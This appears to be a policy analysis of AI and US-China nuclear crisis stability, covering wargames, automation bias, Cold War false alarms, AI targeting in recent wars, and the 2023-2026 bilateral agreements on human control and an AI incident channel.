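These games were about cyber weapons, not AI. If people react to AI-assisted reconnaissance the same way, the results support Qi's warning that the stronger side might be tempted to disarm its opponent. They weaken the idea that the weaker side would quickly strike first, and suggest that it might instead loosen control over its weapons, which would make an accident more likely.

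In one small contest, the more cautious player did worse. The National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a crisis game in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships block its rescue. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that a human team and the model GPT-4 each managed the American response. The humans played more aggressively. In the final turn, China invaded Taiwan in the game against GPT-4 but backed down in the game against the humans, according to the institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report* (2024). The humans and GPT-4 each played only one game, so the difference could easily be chance, but it resembles Payne's finding that opponents took advantage of GPT-5.2 when it showed restraint. An AI adviser that always recommends restraint might therefore keep some accidents from growing but make deliberate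 attacks more tempting.

In a more direct test, officers from both countries would play the side harmed by a strange event and decide whether it was an accident or an attack. Half of them would receive the kind of facts that Qi wants an incident channel to carry. If those facts made no difference to their decisions, the case for the channel would be much weaker. Schneider has run games about accidents with Chinese and American participants in the unofficial talks, but nobody has published results that would answer this question.

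### Whether people trust the machine too much

Qi's worry about AI throughout the command system depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

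An officer who has taken a short course on a new system may be among those who trust it too much. But the experiment tested aircraft recognition by members of the public with nothing at stake, so its results can't show how a general would treat a warning of nuclear attack. Training might well help, and both militaries could provide it without any agreement between them.

In the clearest real case, which involved the United States and China, the chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo passed through several people before anyone caught it, much as Qi predicted. The episode also shows that a human check can still work late in the process, at least when the operation takes hours, though the same review would have been little use for a missile warning.

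Keating notes that the American commander in South Korea told reporters he regularly asked ChatGPT for help with command decisions. A guest on a Lawfare podcast asked what having a human in the loop means if that human gets all their information from AI. The Hoover players were determined to approve every shot, but they could still depend on the system to tell them what they were shooting at.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

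On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked reports directly from the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, asked in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez what an AI system would have done in Petrov's place.

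The two cases required different kinds of judgement. In 1979 the officers checked one source against another, which software could do faster. Petrov had to ask whether the report made political sense. A program might do that too if its designers had thought of the question, but Petrov could think of it himself.

Neither case proves that people are reliable, since we would probably not be discussing these alarms if they had ended in nuclear war. If one officer in five would have passed on each alarm as genuine, there would still have been a 64 per cent chance that both ended well. The machines involved did not use AI, so false warnings were a danger long before the systems that worry the Tsinghua authors.

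Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes how several Cold War crises might have gone if governments had let AI decide whether to launch. This helps explain why humans should make that decision, but Beijing and Washington already agree that they should. It would be more useful for them to know whether an officer in Petrov's position today would still doubt an alarm if a usually reliable program had checked it and rated it 97 per cent likely to be genuine. Nobody has tested this on officers who do that job.

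### AI in recent wars

In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, or about one every four minutes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects and choose among possible targets. Iran used AI to help find tankers and helicopters. The article finds no link between AI and the decision to go to war.

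The campaign also included a mistaken strike on a school in Minab that killed at least 175 people, most of them children. According to Keating, American forces widely used Claude and the Pentagon's Maven Smart System during the campaign, but it isn't clear whether either played a part in that strike. In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to identify members of Hamas. According to some reports, its error rate was about 10 per cent. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people by mistake.

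These wars support Fu Ying's concern about strikes that go beyond their intended limits. At this pace, even an error rate far below Lavender's would produce mistakes. If one in a thousand of those 10,000 targets had been wrong, there would have been ten mistaken strikes in four weeks. Between the United States and China, one such strike could be a repeat of the 1999 US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, but with both militaries now much more powerful. Without records of what the software recommended and what people decided, though, outsiders can't say how many errors AI caused or prevented.

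The wars provide much less evidence about runaway escalation. Neither Iran nor Hamas could answer with nuclear weapons, and the American and Israeli governments wanted to keep attacking. A system that helps people escalate on purpose does not show what would happen if two governments were trying to stop. Even the conflict between India and Pakistan was too short to reveal much.

The war with Iran gives the Tsinghua strategists some reassurance about the search for hidden weapons. For months, American drones circled overhead looking for concealed missiles and drones, while the Iranians tried to fire them before they were found. An attacker who wants to destroy a nuclear arsenal has to find nearly all of it at once, before the victim can respond, and American forces came nowhere near that against a weaker country. China is far larger, and its air defences would make it much harder for American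 drones to circle overhead.

Chinese planners may still read the war differently. A strike in that war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Keating suggests that AI could make such strikes easier to carry out. A country where only one person can order a launch has to worry about that person's survival as well as its missiles. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if AI helped the United States win a conventional war over Taiwan very quickly, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons at once. In that case the AI would have worked as intended, so there would be no malfunction to explain over a hotline.

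### How AI could steady a crisis

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that fears about AI and nuclear stability generally rest on strongly negative assumptions about how uncertainty affects leaders. It suggests that leaders might instead become more careful. Some Hoover players refused to let an untested system fire on its own, and some feared hackers but still did not strike first, which gives this suggestion some support.

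Some researchers also doubt that an unequal race matters as much as Qi thinks. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to change how leaders perceive the risk of escalation. But it expects attacks on a rival's algorithms to become a problem, because blinding a nuclear power could set off an automatic retaliation system. States would have to learn which of the other side's networks to leave alone, which is close to what Colin Kahl's pledge on nuclear command would require.

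China's military doesn't appear to be buying AI to make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests the Chinese military published for suppliers, none of which concerned such decisions. But the most secret projects are unlikely to appear in public requests, and the study barely covers software for warning or planning, where the Chinese experts expect AI to matter most.

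The most direct benefit of AI in a crisis would be more time for leaders to decide. AI Frontiers says leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm a nuclear attack and choose a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten minutes. Suppose leaders have 20 minutes and their staff need ten to check the warning. Software that did the check in two minutes would leave the leaders 18 minutes to decide instead of ten. If they had only nine minutes in total, the staff could not finish the check in time, but the software would still leave seven minutes. This helps only if leaders use the extra time. AI Frontiers warns that people under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised, and they could do that however much time they have.

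Fewer false alarms would also help, but leaders would be more likely to believe any alarm that did occur. In the earlier example, a system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Suppose that in a tense month leaders also put the chance of a real attack on any day at one in 10,000. An alarm would then be about as likely to be false as real, and most leaders would look for more evidence. If AI removed nine out of ten false alarms, they would come about once in 270 years instead of once in 27, but leaders who knew this would be about 91 per cent sure that any alarm was real.

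The better system is safer overall unless leaders would act on a 91 per cent probability of attack but wait at 50 per cent. A government could keep the benefit and avoid that danger by forbidding retaliation based on any single warning system, however accurate, and making sure its missiles could survive long enough for it to wait. This is another reason why a second-strike capability matters so much, and why China's reported move towards launching on warning is worrying even if its software is good.

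AI could also help a government explain its own accidents. In the cyber crisis between A and B, software that searched A's records and found the program's action within a minute could have alerted A's leaders before they made their denial. The alert would not make B believe them, and the software could also make mistakes. But A could have told B the truth before B's leaders had to decide whether to move their launchers.

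## What the two governments have adopted, and whether the unofficial talks helped

Washington and Beijing have reached several agreements on AI without waiting for better evidence about its dangers. Between November 2023 and November 2026, their leaders agreed to hold talks, promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. American and Chinese accounts of these agreements often differ, most of all on military AI.

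### A dialogue that met once

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The following April, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* suggested that officials discuss how human oversight of military AI might prevent unintended escalation, and then turn to dangerous pathogens, forged videos, and AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids.

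The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to China's foreign ministry, the Chinese side objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments did not announce a second meeting, and none took place during the Biden administration.

Ryan Hass, who called the meeting "shambolic", says in the Brookings podcast that the diplomats had not prepared it, so each side arrived with its own expectations about the agenda and the outcome. The two official accounts, one about safety and the other about restrictions, fit this description, but they also fit McGuire's view that Beijing mainly wanted American technology. Better preparation would have helped in either case, because the diplomats would have learned beforehand whether the two agendas could be combined.

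The dialogue met only once, so it can't have done much to produce the Lima statement on nuclear weapons that November. The leaders' diplomats negotiated the statement over a year, and both governments then published nearly the same sentence.

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi at an air base in Busan, South Korea, that October. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI among the fields where the two countries could cooperate, along with money laundering and infectious diseases. The meeting produced a trade truce but no agreement on AI. Official talks on AI did not resume until September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva talks. The unofficial teams held five rounds of talks between February 2024 and February 2026.

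### Beijing, New York and Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. The White House evidently did not consider AI a result worth advertising, though it was not denying the agreement, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already described the aims of the talks in public.

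The American summary also says that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In 2017 American officers refused a dialogue on strategic stability that would have included politics and the economy. The White House has now used the phrase in a document that is mostly about trade and does not connect the phrase with nuclear forces. A Chinese official could reasonably take this as acceptance of the broad Chinese meaning.

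The people in charge of the talks also changed. Diplomats and science officials handled the Geneva round, but trade negotiators now coordinate AI, according to scholars at Fudan University. The trade teams meet often, so they offer a fairly reliable channel. The scholars expected the talks to lean towards trade-related subjects as a result, such as export controls and the governance of AI models. Trade negotiators also have no authority over the armed forces, which would have to carry out most of the Tsinghua–Brookings proposals.

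Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of the economic and trade consultations. They were the first official AI talks with China under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had said they would be.

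Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington on 24 September. The seventh item in the Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains the same two agreements in slightly different words.

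The American text refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese text refers to AI. The Trump administration prefers that name for the technology, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But a duty officer who had only the English text might decide that a drone's ship-recognition software did not count as super intelligence and so did not need to be reported. The group's glossaries were meant to prevent this sort of misunderstanding.

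The agreement on AI incidents does not mention the armed forces in either language. The Chinese list adds, outside the eight items, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", without specifying whether it will cover AI. There may therefore be two separate arrangements, one under trade officials for AI incidents and another under officers for military crises. With both in place during the cyber crisis between A and B, B would not have known which line to use, and the person who answered might not have known that the other line was also in use.

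Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This helps to explain why the agreement doesn't restrict what either side can build.

### What the two sides say about Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", meaning "super intelligence". He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

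These phrases describe different rules. A rule that a person must be involved in any military decision would bar A's cyber defence from disabling a foreign computer on its own. A rule covering only major operations would allow it, because nobody would call the loss of one computer a major operation until the consequences became clear. Many of the accidents that worry the Tsinghua authors start small, so the weaker rule would not cover them. "Involved" is also vaguer than "in control", since an officer who switches the system on in the morning is involved in whatever it does that afternoon, even without controlling it.

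Beijing's account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not present this as an agreement or mention military uses. Beijing may think that "always" covers them, or it may not regard the exchange as a commitment. Xi had said much the same in Washington in September, so the Chinese account gives little reason to think anything changed in Shenzhen.

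The Shenzhen understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firm. Both governments published versions of the Lima sentence, whereas the Shenzhen understanding rests on a television interview from one side and a general remark from the other. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

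### Whether the dialogue and the channel work yet

In September, the Chinese text gave the date of the next exchange as "in November 2026" and the American text as "by November 2026". On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to establish the incident channel, but did not say that it was operating.

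The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but there seem to be no public reports that officials held a separate November session or that the two governments have opened or tested the channel. The governments may have counted the summit itself as the promised exchange, or officials may have met quietly, since neither government has to announce technical meetings.

A conversation between presidents would still be less than some American specialists wanted. In October, according to China Daily, Matt Sheehan wanted the November meeting to turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue. Kyle Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which officials discuss a few incidents that are already public. This would let both sides practise reporting an incident without revealing anything, and show whether the channel reached people who could find out what happened. Trump and Xi expect to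 meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's official position

Beijing's formal position has changed little in five years. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government warned of "strategic miscalculation", lost trust, escalating conflicts and damage to the global strategic balance. It urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It repeated its calls for prudence and human control in an arms control white paper in November 2025. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability and make miscalculation and escalation more likely. He said weapons should remain under human control, according to AsiaOne.

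These statements are close to the Tsinghua strategists' case. Outsiders cannot learn from them which Chinese weapons already choose targets without a person, or what a Chinese officer must do before approving a strike. China also insists that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it sees American chip controls as that kind of barrier. An American negotiator who raises human control is therefore likely to hear about chip controls as well.

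In the Chinese government, AI belongs to the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. The US government spreads the work across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Because the trade teams coordinate the dialogue, the Chinese officials who know most about military AI may not have regular counterparts in it.

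### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments have also met three times since 2023 to discuss responsible military use of AI. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, the United States supported the final document and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but neither China nor the United States did.

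The United States has also promoted its own political declaration on military AI since 2023, but China has not joined it. Beijing generally prefers United Nations rules and would find a declaration drafted in Washington hard to accept, whatever its content.

Both governments have refused multilateral documents and then made bilateral agreements on the same subject. The Lima sentence came soon after Seoul, and the two countries agreed on an incident channel seven months after both declined to sign in Spain. The bilateral texts were narrower, which probably made them easier to accept. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, said at the Tsinghua lecture that the two powers should make the rules instead of waiting for Europe. Neither government has taken up the moratorium on crossing technical thresholds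 that Robin Geiss suggested there.

### The proposals and the outcomes

The table compares the main Tsinghua–Brookings proposals with what the governments had announced by early December 2026. "Partly adopted" means the governments agreed to something similar but weaker, or agreed to the proposal but had not put it into practice.

| Proposal | What the governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (reported by both teams, April 2024) | Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024 | Adopted |
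| Official talks on AI (both teams) | One meeting in 2024; a new dialogue agreed in September 2026 | Partly adopted |
| Extending the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons (Sun) | Bessent reports an understanding on major military operations; the Chinese account does not mention it | Partly adopted |
| A channel for clarifying strange events (Qi), or a military hotline for AI incidents (Jiang) | Agreed in general terms in September 2026, with no sign yet that it works | Partly adopted |
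| Exchanging principles for testing military AI (Kahl) | Bessent expects an exchange on testing advanced models, with no mention of weapons | Partly adopted |
| Limits on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command networks (Kahl, Sisson, Jiang) | None announced | Not adopted |
| A shared definition of "meaningful human control" (Jiang) | None announced | Not adopted |
| Notice of exercises or deployments that use AI (Kahl, Sun) | None announced | Not adopted |
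| A shared catalogue of failures (Kahl) and joint crisis simulations (Sun) | None announced | Not adopted |
| Grading weapons by level of automation (Fu, 2020) | None announced | Not adopted |

The talks on testing could reasonably count as "not adopted", because Bessent was describing models that companies release to the public, while Kahl was describing reconnaissance and weapons. The new dialogue would count as "adopted" if officials began to meet regularly.

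The governments have mostly accepted proposals that place little burden on their armed forces. They have not adopted any proposal that would require a military to disclose its systems or give up a method of attack. The difference in burden would explain this pattern even if no official had read the group's papers, so the table alone can't show that the unofficial talks had an effect.

### Whether the unofficial talks made a difference

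The Lima statement is the best evidence that the unofficial talks helped. In April 2024 Brookings reported that the two teams had reached a common understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi said almost the same thing. According to the Brookings article, the teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other on such questions.

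But the two governments could have agreed on the same sentence without the unofficial talks. The United States had made a broader promise with Britain and France in 2022, so the American government needed no persuading about the principle. In Lima, China stated it jointly with the United States for the first time. The unofficial talks might have helped by showing Chinese officials that the Americans were serious, or by showing American officials that Beijing would accept a narrow sentence about the final decision. No one has published evidence that either happened. The principle was also easy to accept. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments have found it fairly easy to disavow launches by an algorithm, although they have made no formal commitment to renounce them.

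The fact that the Lima statement followed the unofficial talks is only weak evidence that the talks helped. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leaders had an 80 per cent chance of making the statement if the talks helped and a 60 per cent chance if they did not. Someone who was undecided should then become only about 57 per cent confident that the talks helped. Adopting a more unusual proposal would be much better evidence. Suppose the governments' chance of adopting Qi's exact list of facts to exchange was 20 per cent with the group's help and 2 per cent without it. If they adopted the list, the same undecided person should become about 91 per cent confident. So far they have not adopted anything so distinctive.

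The incident channel isn't good evidence that the unofficial talks helped. Jiang and Sisson published their latest proposals less than two weeks before American officials suggested a notification mechanism in New York. Members of the group had discussed crisis channels for much longer, but so had other American researchers, and the Washington–Moscow hotline was an obvious model. The American proposal could have come from any of these, or from officials who had worked on the existing lines to Beijing.

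There is little testimony from officials on whether the talks helped. AsiaOne says the dialogue's work "helps inform official discussions" but gives no example. Hass and R. David Edelman, both former officials, defend unofficial talks from experience, but they also take part in this dialogue. No serving official seems to have publicly credited the group with any agreement. This is weak evidence against influence, because Edelman values the talks partly for letting governments deny any connection with them. If the talks work as he describes, officials would use the group's ideas without crediting it.

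There are also good rival explanations for the 2026 agreements. Hass points out that when the leaders announced AI talks in May, they knew they would meet again in September, which created an expectation of progress by then. He thinks the two sides were most concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators believe Washington asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. This claim is hard to test and suits Beijing, but it could be partly true, because a government that sees its lead shrinking has more reason to want to know what its rival is doing.

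The governments may also influence the experts. Xiao Qian's preferred starting point moved from weapons to misuse by non-state actors, the subject that Bessent had chosen. She may have been adapting her advice to what officials would accept. But if experts choose proposals that governments already favour, many of those proposals will be adopted without their help. In April 2024, well before Bessent did, Brookings had suggested discussing pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, so the group did not simply copy the official agenda.

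On this evidence, the unofficial talks probably made the Lima statement somewhat easier to reach, and may have done the same for the incident channel. It seems less likely that either agreement depended on them. The talks may matter more for details officials have not yet settled, such as who answers the channel and what that person may say, because the group, unlike the trade negotiators, has worked on these questions for years. According to AsiaOne, neither government had publicly endorsed the group's latest proposals by mid-September 2026. The agreement in Washington a week later included a channel but none of the proposed limits on attacking nuclear command networks.
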